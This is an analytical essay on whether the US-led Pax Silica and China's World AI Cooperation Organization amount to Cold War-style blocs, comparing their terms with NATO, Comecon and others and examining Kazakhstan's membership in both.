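The Dutch government, which is fighting the MATCH Act, joined the American-led Pax Silica in June 2026. Joining required little of it, because the members make almost no specific promises to one another. China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has a founding agreement and headquarters in Shanghai, but China became the first country to ratify the agreement only in November. Neither group is known to bar its members from joining the other, so neither is yet a bloc like NATO or the Warsaw Pact.

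### What Pax Silica's members have signed

The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel adopted the *Pax Silica Declaration* in Washington in December 2025. The name combines the Latin word for peace with silica, the compound that manufacturers refine into silicon for chips, according to Lokmat Times.

The signatories agree that AI depends on a long supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and models, and that they should reduce "excessive dependencies" within it. They want to cooperate on investment security and protecting sensitive technology. They also want to shield their companies from "overcapacity and unfair dumping practices", a common Western complaint about Chinese industry, though China does not appear in the text.

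In the Pax Silica declaration, the governments "affirm", "recognize", "believe" and "seek". Their firmest promise is that they "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. The declaration never uses "shall", the word that usually marks an obligation in a treaty. It sets up no council, vote, budget or penalty, and has no procedure for leaving. The December text in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* includes a sentence recalling President Trump's call for "enduring economic alliances", but a copy on a Lithuanian government website does not.

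India joined in February 2026. The European Union, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands followed in June, according to the Swedish trade-press report *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (Evertiq, 2026). By August the declaration had 25 signatories, according to TNW's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* instead counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, or 26 in total. The counts may differ because of Taiwan, which Washington does not recognise as a state.

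Bean notes that critics call the initiative non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and find it odd that Canada and Mexico are missing. He defends it anyway as the best-placed grouping of its kind.

At a summit in June, the United States also offered governments a looser text, the AI Opportunity Statement. Combs (2026) reports in *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* that 35 countries signed it. At least nine of them must have been outside Pax Silica, whichever count of its members is right.

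### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten Pax Silica members signed a more detailed text, the San Francisco Declaration, at a retreat in San Francisco. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists them as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. The US State Department presented the declaration as the step from agreed principles to practical cooperation.

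The signatories identify two kinds of asset to protect. One is sensitive technology, including the materials, software and know-how behind it, where theft or transfer could give a hostile government a military advantage or undue economic leverage. The other is infrastructure, such as ports, power networks, communications and the digital platforms that coordinate them. They plan five working groups, on:

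- policies that encourage innovation
- the adoption of advanced AI in major industries
- cooperation on supply chains
- "safe harbours" and supply-chain security hubs
- the security and resilience of AI

One sentence, "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all", sounds a little like NATO's promise to treat an attack on one member as an attack on all, but vigilance is a much smaller commitment than military help. The signatories also call for stronger enforcement of their national policies on sensitive technology. Each government decides its own policy, whereas CoCom's members had common lists and could veto one another's sales.

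Neither Taiwan, home of TSMC, nor the Netherlands, home of ASML, had signed the San Francisco text by the time of the retreat. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Netherlands, Germany and Sweden would sign within days. Nine days later, *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, still counted only nine partners besides the United States. Washington's three texts have attracted 35, about 25 and ten signatories. The San Francisco text is the most detailed and has the fewest, but it is also the newest, so some governments may need more time.

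It is also unclear who will pay. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains, and hoped private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add to it. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of this Congress had appropriated or the department had spent.

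In August the department invited applications to build a "Silicon Highway", a system that would use AI to check cargo, starting in Panama. Applicants had eight days to apply for up to $50 million, though the public notice listed the programme's estimated total funding as $0. By mid-November Bureaucracy Times had been unable to confirm that anyone had received an award. A Senate committee has asked the State Department for a strategy that covers Pax Silica.

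Adjusted for inflation, the whole Pax Silica Fund would be about 0.3 per cent of the American aid that helped hold CoCom together in 1949. Washington's main inducement today is access to American chips, which costs it nothing to offer.

### Protests in the Philippines

Signing a vague declaration can still lead to large commitments. The Philippine government has agreed to develop an industrial hub for Pax Silica at New Clark City, about two hours from Manila. Maxwell describes the site as the size of 3,000 football fields, or about 16 square kilometres. Government estimates put its water use at up to 90 million litres a day, enough for 450,000 people at 200 litres each.

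More than 70 organisations have formed the Network Opposed to Pax Silica, and tens of thousands of people have joined protests, including one outside the American embassy in August. Farmers, students and activists say the hub would strain scarce water and electricity and could displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people.

New Clark City lies on land that was once part of the reservation around Clark Air Base, which the United States used throughout the Cold War. American forces left Clark in 1991 after a volcano buried it in ash. That September the Philippine Senate voted 12 to 11 against a treaty that would have let the US Navy stay at nearby Subic Bay, and the navy left the following year. Opponents of a foreign presence in the Philippines have therefore won before, against a much closer military relationship than Pax Silica.

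The protests are weak evidence of whether Pax Silica is a bloc. Britain and West Germany stayed in NATO despite the missile protests of 1983. The reported complaints in the Philippines are mostly about land, water and power, which people might also raise against a Chinese data centre. The protests would matter more to the comparison if they made the Philippine government cancel the hub or leave the group, because Washington's response would show what it thinks members owe it.

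### What WAICO's members have signed

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization on 26 July 2025, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Premier Li Qiang announced the plan at a conference in Shanghai. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* describes the original offer as training, research partnerships and shared open-source models, mainly for developing countries.

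For almost a year no other government announced that it would join. Then, on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed an agreement in Shanghai. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) summarises the terms. WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and seeks AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair" for all humanity. It will work by "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", a stock phrase of Chinese diplomacy. The ministry lists Shanghai as the headquarters, and TNW reports that WAICO has set up a secretariat there. The ministry's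 summary does not describe any governing council, voting rules, membership fees, penalties or way to leave.

Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that several sent only an ambassador, and Vietnam sent an acting head of mission. Vietnam has a long-running dispute with China over islands in the South China Sea, so it is unlikely to have joined as a Chinese client state.

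WAICO had 38 members by mid-August. Xinhua reported that it still had 38 on 9 November, when foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China would welcome more. China's legislature had ratified the agreement three days earlier, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), and Guo said China was the first member to ratify it. He also spoke of moving ahead with preparations and getting the organisation running, so WAICO was evidently still being set up almost four months after the signing.

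Guo said WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and building skills in developing countries. According to state media, China has promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places, though TNW notes that nobody has independently confirmed the figure. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China was already making progress in South-East Asia with this kind of help.

Cold War governments did this too. In 1960 the Soviet Union opened what became Patrice Lumumba University in Moscow for students from Asia, Africa and Latin America. The university won the Soviets some goodwill, but governments that sent students there took on no obligation to the Warsaw Pact.

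China's most attractive offer is its open-weight models. TNW reports that Alibaba's Qwen family passed three billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's Gemma and 227 million for Meta's Llama across 2026. But anyone can download Qwen for free, whether or not their government belongs to WAICO, so China cannot use it to reward members or punish those who leave unless it makes future models harder to get. Washington can refuse to license American chips, so Pax Silica is more likely than WAICO to become a tool for disciplining its members.

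### How each side describes the two groups

At the launch of Pax Silica, American officials called it "a positive-sum partnership" and said it was "not about isolating others", LatestLY reported. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs the initiative, has been more combative. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, he presented it as part of a plan to "win the AI race" and make American-led systems "the global default". He said opponents were using supply chains for political coercion and using dependency "as a leash". When India joined, he said the signatories were rejecting "weaponised dependency" (Lokmat Times, *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*).

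Chinese state media describe Pax Silica as an attempt to shut China out. In Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), Zhang Mengran and Zhong Jianli call it "an exclusive small circle" and argue that excluding China will raise costs, slow innovation and deprive the members' own companies of a market. Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies told the state newspaper Global Times that Washington was "drawing a digital curtain". Li's phrase adapts Churchill's Cold War image of the iron curtain, even though Beijing often accuses Americans of a Cold War mentality.

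Beijing presents WAICO as open to everyone. President Xi Jinping called it a response to the Global South, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the same conference that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). In November the state newspaper Economic Daily argued that developing countries have too little say in AI governance and that current arrangements are badly fragmented. The first complaint is fair, since rich countries dominate groups such as the G7. But fragmentation is an odd argument for WAICO, because a new organisation without most of the leading chip-making countries adds to it.

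American officials have said less about WAICO in public. A draft State Department letter, unsent as of August, discourages "duplicative initiatives" without naming WAICO. At UN talks in July, the United States mainly argued that heavy regulation would hold back discoveries, an objection to a style of governance more than to a particular organisation.

Each government criticises the other more accurately than it describes itself. Helberg's remark about a leash fits China's restrictions on gallium and rare earths, and the Chinese warning about lost markets fits ASML's situation. But a plan to make American systems the global default can't be entirely positive-sum for Chinese companies, and an organisation that China proposed, hosts and was first to ratify isn't neutral just because anyone may join.

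### The obligations compared

The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 and the Warsaw Treaty of 1955 were much more demanding. Under each treaty, members promised to help one another against an armed attack, though each could decide what help to give, and promised not to make agreements that conflicted with the treaty. Comecon, the Soviet-led economic council, began in January 1949 with little more than a public announcement, and its members did not sign a charter until December 1959.

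| | NATO | Warsaw Pact | Comecon | Pax Silica | WAICO, as China summarises the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual defence | Yes | Yes, for attacks in Europe | No | No | No |
| Binding decisions | Only by consensus | Formally by consultation, but Moscow commanded the joint forces | Members could decline to take part | None | None described |
| Exclusivity | No conflicting commitments | No conflicting alliances | No formal ban on other memberships | None | None described |
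| Enforcement | No penalties in the treaty | No penalties in the treaty, but invasion in practice | No penalties in the charter, but Soviet pressure in practice | None | None described |
| Exit | After 20 years, with a year's notice | After 20 years, with a year's notice | Six months' notice under the charter | No procedure, and nothing to stop a member leaving | None described |

Members of a bloc have obligations that prevent them from joining the rival group. NATO and the Warsaw Pact both meet this definition under their treaties. Pax Silica does not, and nothing in China's account of WAICO suggests that WAICO does.

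Comecon wouldn't have qualified on paper, but everyone rightly treated it as part of the Soviet bloc, because Soviet troops and loyal communist parties kept its European members obedient to Moscow. Moscow had shown this kind of control even before Comecon existed. In July 1947 Czechoslovakia accepted an invitation to discuss the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid for Europe. No treaty forbade it to attend, but it withdrew within days after Stalin objected.

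The texts of Pax Silica and WAICO are therefore only part of the evidence. Japan, South Korea, Australia and Britain have separate defence alliances with the United States, which give Washington influence that does not appear in the *Pax Silica Declaration*. Other members, such as India and the UAE, have no such alliance. China has much less military power over WAICO's members than the Soviet Union had over Comecon's, and keeps no armies in Brazil, Indonesia or Tanzania.

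### Are the two groups rivals?

Pax Silica deals mainly with who makes and controls the physical parts of AI, while WAICO deals with rules, training and access. A government could want secure supplies of chips from one and free training from the other without contradicting itself. Membership in both is therefore weaker evidence against blocs than it would be if both groups asked for the same thing.

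Pax Silica's closest Cold War counterpart is probably CoCom, which also had no treaty. But Pax Silica is broader and vaguer, and nobody needs its approval to sell anything.

WAICO is more like the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow. The Soviet Union and ten other communist states founded it in 1956, two years after West European governments set up CERN in Geneva. Dubna offered its members laboratories and training that few of them could have afforded alone. It reflected the division of Europe more than it caused it. WAICO's membership is much more mixed, with democracies such as Brazil and Indonesia alongside Iran and Belarus, which suggests that countries are not yet sorting themselves by political system.

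Both groups encourage other countries to adopt AI. One of the San Francisco working groups deals with adoption, and the *Pax Silica Declaration* supports a "trusted ecosystem" of AI developers and vendors. WAICO would help spread Chinese models and expertise. A ministry can train its staff in both the United States and China, but once it builds a national system on one company's models and chips, switching becomes expensive. Contracts with companies may therefore divide countries more firmly than either group's rules.

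### NATO and Comecon after one year

One objection is that this comparison is unfair, because Pax Silica will be a year old this month and WAICO is less than five months old, while most people picture NATO as it was decades after its founding.

Pax Silica has five planned working groups and a fund that Congress may not yet have financed. At nearly the same age, in April 1950, NATO already had a council of foreign ministers, a defence committee, five regional planning groups and an agreed strategy. All 12 members had ratified the treaty within five months of signing it, and Congress had voted about $1 billion in military aid for them. NATO still lacked a secretary general, a permanent headquarters and a joint command. Its members added these only after North Korea invaded the South that June, and General Eisenhower's command in Europe did not begin work until 1951.

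Comecon gives the sceptic's critics a stronger argument. In its first year it held two council sessions and set up a small bureau in Moscow. The council met once in 1950 and then not again until 1954. Pax Silica and WAICO compare quite well with Comecon on institutions alone. Yet by the end of 1949, a decade before Comecon had a charter, its members had largely cut off trade with communist Yugoslavia. They were punishing it for leaving Moscow's camp after its leader, Tito, broke with Stalin.

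Neither AI group has done anything like this. Either could still quickly become a firmer bloc in a crisis, as NATO did after the invasion of South Korea, and a Chinese attack or blockade against Taiwan would be the most likely cause. Without such a crisis, the signs of a firmer bloc would be that the leading power treats members better than outsiders and penalises countries that join the other side.

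American chip policy doesn't show a pattern of rewarding alignment so far. Washington loosened its controls on the UAE in July 2026, and the UAE signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, which could look like such a reward. But Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, signed the same declaration four days before the November rule on chip licences took effect, and the rule treats it like Indonesia and Brazil, which are founding members of WAICO. Washington was worried that chips would be diverted to China, and it did not exempt Singapore for belonging to Pax Silica.

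## States that join both sides: Kazakhstan and its Cold War counterparts

Kazakhstan signed the *Pax Silica Declaration* on 25 June 2026 and WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July, and it is the only country known to belong to both groups. American officials have drafted a letter telling governments to choose, but there is no public evidence that they sent it. Several Cold War states also had formal ties to both sides, and some suffered for it. Kazakhstan has lost nothing so far, though it depends on Washington for the chips in its most ambitious project.

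### American chips and Chinese equipment

Both of Kazakhstan's national supercomputers run on Nvidia H200 chips, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. The first supercomputer started late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence. The country's two main Kazakh-language models, KazLLM and Sherkala, build on models that Meta published. Google has also agreed to run a cloud-computing node in Astana.

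The largest project is Data Center Valley in Ekibastuz, a coal-mining and power-generating city. In June 2026 the AI ministry and the telecoms company Kazakhtelecom signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American developer that works with Nvidia. Zhaslan Madiyev, the AI minister, says the site will run 100,000 chips, including Nvidia's GB300 and Vera Rubin, at a planned cost of $10 billion. The US government does not let China buy chips this advanced. But much of the project is still only planned. Madiyev hopes to open 186 megawatts of capacity in 2027, less than a fifth of the one gigawatt the government eventually wants.

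Chinese companies are also involved in Data Center Valley. When President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev visited Shanghai in July, Kazakh and Chinese companies signed more than 70 agreements with a stated value of over $15 billion, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Prepares for China Investment Forum While Pursuing U.S. AI Ties* (2026). The agreements covered Data Center Valley, projects with Huawei, robotics and AI for cars. Stated values are a poor guide to what companies will build, but Kazakhstan already relied on Chinese technology before these deals. GMF, an American think tank, finds that Central Asian states have become dependent on China and Russia at every layer of their technology.

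The November 2026 chip rule limits how far Kazakhstan can work with both sides. At a site with 100,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's B200, the rule would require suppliers to get a licence if Chinese companies used more than about one in 300 of the chips. Kazakhstan can therefore buy Chinese equipment for Ekibastuz more easily than it can sell Chinese customers time on the American chips there.

### What Kazakhstan offers

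Kazakhstan mined about 40 per cent of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 per cent of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors, second only to Canada. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) adds that the country processes uranium into fuel pellets and produces beryllium, tantalum, titanium and copper. One company plans to make 15 tonnes of gallium a year and has a long-term agreement to supply Mitsubishi. Because China makes nearly all of the world's gallium, 15 tonnes would roughly double production outside China.

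When Jacob Helberg, who runs Pax Silica, welcomed Kazakhstan, he mentioned the minerals and the country's position on the Middle Corridor, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative to Advance AI Economy* (2026). The corridor is a trade route to Europe across the Caspian Sea that avoids Russia.

The Kazakh government has given different reasons for joining each group. Oil makes up about half of the country's exports, and *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (Government of Kazakhstan, 2026) presents Pax Silica as a way to attract investment and process minerals at home instead of exporting them raw. For WAICO, Madiyev stressed the chance to help write international rules, and Tokayev told the Shanghai conference that "no country should remain only a consumer of artificial intelligence". *Why Kazakhstan's WAICO Membership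 Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (Omirgazy, 2026) reports that Kazakhstan has offered to host WAICO's first meeting and its Central Asian office.

Russia gives Kazakhstan another, older reason to join both sides. Kazakhstan calls its foreign policy "multi-vector", meaning it seeks good relations with several powers and exclusive ties with none. Harvard's Belfer Center describes this as "double-hedging". Kazakhstan leans towards China for protection against Russia, and towards the United States, Europe, Turkey and others for protection against both. Choosing Washington over Beijing would disrupt its hedge against Russia as well as its trade. A picture of two AI blocs leaves out Russia, the third large power Kazakhstan is balancing.

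### The letter

On 14 August 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department was preparing to make its partners choose sides in AI. *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (Martina, 2026) quotes an undated draft addressed to the 35 governments that signed the American AI Opportunity Statement. In it, State Department officials urged those governments to "choose deliberately" and wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". They argued that signing the *Pax Silica Declaration* was a commitment that a government could not combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". They did not name China or WAICO, but an American official told Reuters that a country could hardly be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while joining a Chinese initiative with a competing vision.

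The declaration contains no such rule. If Washington sent the letter and acted on it, governments that had signed a loose statement of intent would in effect have accepted exclusive membership, and Pax Silica would be much closer to being a bloc.

Expulsion from Pax Silica would by itself do Kazakhstan little harm. Bean, who supports the initiative, concedes that it has produced few tangible results. Losing access to American chips would be far worse, but there is no reference to export licences in the passages that Reuters published.

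Washington had reason to expect Kazakhstan to join both sides. Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan supports China’s global AI cooperation plan* reports that Tokayev endorsed China's proposed AI organisation in Beijing just after the September 2025 summit of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. That was three months before Pax Silica existed and nine months before the United States admitted Kazakhstan to it. When asked in January 2026 about countries like Kazakhstan with close ties to China, Helberg distinguished minerals from chip manufacturing, saying that "different issues raise different levels of sensitivity".

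Helberg's distinction is more useful than the letter's. The Kazakh government's published summary of the WAICO agreement lists cooperation on civilian AI, standards and safety, but no commitments on data sharing, computing access or controlled technology, according to The Times of Central Asia. On that evidence, WAICO membership is irrelevant to whether Kazakhstan can be trusted to sell uranium. It could matter for a data centre with Nvidia chips, although Huawei's contracts would matter more.

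### How Astana responded

The Kazakh government has not publicly answered the draft letter. As of 10 September, The Times of Central Asia had found no public evidence that Kazakhstan had received a demand to choose, and on 22 October RUSI still listed the country as a member of both groups. It is not publicly known whether Washington has since sent the letter.

Paul Kapur, the US assistant secretary of state for the region, may have delivered the message in person. Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO* (2026), from the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, cites a report by the website Cronos.Asia that he visited Astana in late August and expressed concern that Kazakhstan had joined two "mutually exclusive" initiatives. Only Cronos.Asia seems to have reported this independently, and nobody has published the Kazakh reply.

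Around the same time, Tokayev told Xinhua that AI should not become "a new instrument of geopolitical confrontation and pressure", and that Kazakhstan's approach was in line with China's. He was speaking to a Chinese state agency before a summit with Chinese leaders, and he had taken much the same position a year earlier, so his remarks may not have been the answer to Washington that some readers took them to be.

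Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) treats new Kazakh-Chinese projects as further signs of resistance. On 18 August the two countries' academies of sciences agreed to build an AI platform for research, but negotiators had probably arranged this before the Reuters report came out four days earlier. Uzbekistan, which belongs only to WAICO, was more direct. Bobur Khodjaev, a presidential aide, said that American companies had the best chips and models and Chinese ones had much cheaper open models, and that "we would like to have access to both".

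Wilder Alejandro Sánchez, a Washington consultant whom Azattyq Asia interviewed, thinks Kazakhstan was not wrong to join both groups but failed to foresee that the United States would object. He warns that U.S. pressure could backfire, because on some questions Kazakhstan would not choose the United States over China.

Haidar's *Experts* (2026) makes a more hopeful argument, suggesting that AI may reward countries for making different systems work together, so that exclusive partnerships become harder to sustain. That is plausible for technical standards and open models, but less so for advanced chips, because the government that licenses them can attach whatever conditions it likes.

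Kazakhstan was not one of the ten governments that signed the San Francisco Declaration in November. More than a dozen other Pax Silica states had not signed it by then either, so Kazakhstan's absence may not be a sign of American displeasure.

### Other ways to hedge

Singapore helped to found Pax Silica, but China has still invited it to join WAICO. In a September parliamentary reply published by Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2026), the minister said that the government was considering the invitation. She said that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations had no position on either group, and that comparing initiatives one by one was less meaningful than looking at Singapore's whole relationship with each partner. The invitation is good evidence that Beijing does not require exclusivity. The new chip licensing showed that Washington has not rewarded Singapore's loyalty either.

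India and the United Arab Emirates belong to both Pax Silica and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China and Russia. India co-founded BRICS, and the UAE joined in 2024. This is a weaker form of dual membership than Kazakhstan's, because BRICS does not stop its members from working with other countries on technology. India joined Pax Silica in February 2026 while hosting the first global AI summit held in a developing country. It has not joined WAICO, and it has reason to be wary of a Chinese organisation because Indian and Chinese soldiers killed one another on their disputed border in 2020.

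The UAE shows that a state can keep its memberships but still have to make concessions. Its leading AI company, G42, agreed to phase out Chinese hardware before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In February 2026, G42 proposed a system to continuously track the location and use of its American chips. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* describes the system as designed for Pax Silica's compliance demands. A headline alongside MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* links Washington's looser chip controls on the UAE to Emirati support in the conflict with Iran. The UAE seems to have gained access to the chips by providing military help and controlling its hardware, and nobody asked it to leave BRICS.

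Indonesia and Malaysia are in WAICO but not Pax Silica, and they too want American technology. Malaysia hosts many data centres that run on Nvidia chips. In July 2025 it began requiring permits to re-export powerful American AI chips, which helped Washington enforce its controls on China. Indonesia joined BRICS in 2025 while applying to join the OECD, a group of mostly rich market democracies.

### Cold War states with ties to both sides

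Yugoslavia was a communist state that took American weapons. After its break with Stalin in 1948, the United States gave it more than $1 billion in economic and military aid over the next decade. In 1954 Yugoslavia signed a defence pact with Greece and Turkey, both members of NATO. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev visited Belgrade the next year to repair relations, and Yugoslavia grew closer to Moscow without giving up its ties with the West. It arranged to take part in some of the work of Comecon, the Soviet-led economic bloc, in 1964 and signed a trade agreement with the European Economic Community in 1970. The United States never obtained Yugoslavia's exclusive loyalty, but it valued having a communist country outside Moscow's control.

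Romania did something similar from inside the Soviet bloc. While belonging to the Warsaw Pact and Comecon, it joined the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) in 1971 and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in 1972, both of which the United States had led in creating. To join GATT, Romania had to promise that its imports from members would grow at least as fast as its total imports, because tariffs were almost meaningless in its planned economy. Moscow tolerated these memberships, probably because Romania's Communist Party kept firm control at home and did not try to leave the Warsaw Pact. When Hungary announced in November 1956 that it was leaving the pact, Soviet troops overthrew its government within days.

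Finland is perhaps the closest counterpart to Kazakhstan. It was a small economy beside a much larger communist power, and it needed Western markets. It signed a cooperation agreement with Comecon in May 1973 and a free-trade agreement with the European Economic Community that October. But Finland had a security treaty with the Soviet Union, and its leaders took care to reassure Moscow before making Western commitments. They had learned to be careful in 1958, when the Soviet Union withdrew its ambassador and stopped trade talks because it disliked a new Finnish coalition, which resigned within months.

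Many other governments avoided both alliances. Twenty-five countries attended the first summit of the Non-Aligned Movement in Belgrade in 1961, and by 1989 the movement had more than 100 members. Members were supposed to stay out of alliances connected with the great powers' conflicts, though some, like Cuba, clearly favoured one side. Kazakhstan, by contrast, has joined both AI groups. But non-aligned governments also took what they could from each side. In the late 1950s India was building one steelworks with Soviet help, another with West German help and a third with British help.

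The superpowers used this dependence as leverage. From 1965 to 1967, Lyndon Johnson released American grain to India a little at a time, partly to make it reform its farming and partly because he resented its criticism of the Vietnam War. India changed its farm policy but kept criticising the war, and in 1971 it signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union.

Egypt's experience is the clearest warning for the State Department. The country bought Soviet-bloc weapons in 1955 and recognised communist China in May 1956. That June, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles called neutrality an "immoral and shortsighted conception" except in rare circumstances, and in July he withdrew an offer to help pay for the Aswan High Dam. He also had other reasons, including opposition in Congress and doubts about Egypt's finances. Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal a week later, and the Soviet Union eventually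 paid for much of the dam.

### How many states should be in both groups?

Pax Silica and WAICO have one member in common, which looks like very few. There is no published estimate of how many to expect, but a rough one can be calculated. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, counted 25 Pax Silica signatories by August. One is the European Union, which signed as a body (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), so 24 are states. TNW puts WAICO's membership at 38. If the United Nations' 193 members joined each group without regard to the other, about 24 × 38 ÷ 193, or 4.7, would be in both. An overlap of one or none would then occur only about 3 per cent of the time.

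Kazakhstan is probably the only state in both Pax Silica and WAICO. Omirgazy names Qatar, a Pax Silica member, among WAICO's founders, but Reuters in August and RUSI in October counted only Kazakhstan in both groups.

Governments do not join at random. Pax Silica has mostly recruited rich countries that make or finance technology, while WAICO offers training and cheap models to poorer ones. The World Bank's 2025 classification lists at least 19 of the 24 Pax Silica states as high-income, but apparently only Russia and Brunei in WAICO. The calculation can account for this difference by treating rich and poorer countries separately. The table assumes that the one Pax Silica state missing from the available lists is also rich.

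| | UN members | In Pax Silica | In WAICO | Expected in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-income states | 64 | 20 | 2 | 0.6 |
| All other states | 129 | 4 | 36 | 1.1 |
| Total | 193 | 24 | 38 | 1.7 |

The expected overlap falls from 4.7 to 1.7, and an overlap of one or none would now occur more than 40 per cent of the time. Wealth alone could therefore account for most of the gap between the groups.

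Calculating the expected overlap by continent gives about 4.4, hardly lower than before. WAICO has at least 13 African members and Pax Silica apparently has none, which reduces the expected overlap. But TNW counts 12 Asian countries among WAICO's founders, and many of Pax Silica's members are also Asian, which offsets most of that reduction.

This does not rule out pressure. Most of the rich countries in Pax Silica are also American allies, so the calculation cannot separate the effect of wealth from that of alliance. Membership lists also don't show whether a government stayed out of WAICO because it feared losing American chips or because it had no use for WAICO's training courses.

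The four Pax Silica members without high incomes are more informative, because WAICO has more to offer them. Kazakhstan joined both groups. The other three had reasons to keep their distance from a Chinese organisation before US officials drafted a letter. India has a border dispute with China, the Philippines has one in the South China Sea, and Argentina's president, Javier Milei, declined to join BRICS in 2023.

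### Does joining both count against the analogy?

Dual membership was more common in the Cold War's economic institutions than it is in today's AI groups. By 1988, five of Comecon's ten members, including Poland and Hungary, also belonged to GATT. The Soviet bloc was still distinct militarily, since no state ever belonged to both NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Kazakhstan's membership in both AI groups shows that neither is exclusive yet, but not that the world has no blocs or that hedging is new.

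A better reason to doubt that blocs are forming is that China has no counterpart to the Warsaw Pact. Its only formal defence treaty is with North Korea.

The penalties for joining both groups would reveal more than the number of states that join both. Yugoslavia faced a Soviet-bloc trade blockade and Egypt lost American money for its dam, whereas Romania faced little penalty for joining the IMF. For Kazakhstan, the likeliest penalty is a refusal to license chips for Ekibastuz. A refusal would be hard to interpret, because Washington might also fear that the chips would end up serving Chinese companies. One way to tell would be to offer Kazakhstan the safeguards that the UAE has accepted. If Kazakhstan agreed to them and Washington still insisted that it leave WAICO, Washington would be objecting to the membership itself.

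## Forums that include both rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union were both members of the United Nations throughout the Cold War. Over time, they also took part in a shared nuclear agency, scientific exchanges, an emergency line and a research institute. The United States and China now take part in UN talks on AI and have agreed to hold bilateral talks, both much earlier in their rivalry than similar arrangements came in the Cold War. But the two governments have promised little beyond talking, and inspectors would have much less to count with AI than they did with nuclear missiles.

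### What the superpowers shared

The first and most ambitious plan failed. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines. Its inspectors could go anywhere, and no government could veto punishment for breaking the rules. Once the system worked, the United States would give up its bombs.

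The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy all atomic bombs first, and to keep its veto. Baruch's plan would have required Moscow to open its territory and stop its bomb project while the Americans were still armed, whereas the Soviet plan would have required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check on Moscow. In December a UN commission approved the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not work without the Soviets, who tested their own bomb in 1949.

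Later agreements had a better chance because they did not restrict the superpowers' own weapons. President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in December 1953, and it began work in 1957 with both superpowers as members. They agreed that the agency would promote civilian nuclear power and check that countries did not use its help to make weapons. Its inspections became much more important after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which made them mandatory for members without nuclear weapons. The superpowers cooperated because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb, and Moscow particularly feared a nuclear-armed West Germany. But the agency had no authority over the superpowers' arsenals, which grew from about 6,000 warheads in 1957 to more than 60,000 by the mid-1980s.

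In January 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange scientists, students, films and exhibitions, and they kept renewing the agreement until the end of 1979. Scientific contacts grew from there, according to Brookings' *What the Cold War can teach Washington about Chinese tech tensions*. Later in 1958 both countries published some of their nuclear fusion research, and the next year their academies of science began their own exchanges. Between 1972 and 1974 the governments signed 11 more agreements, which led to 250 working groups.

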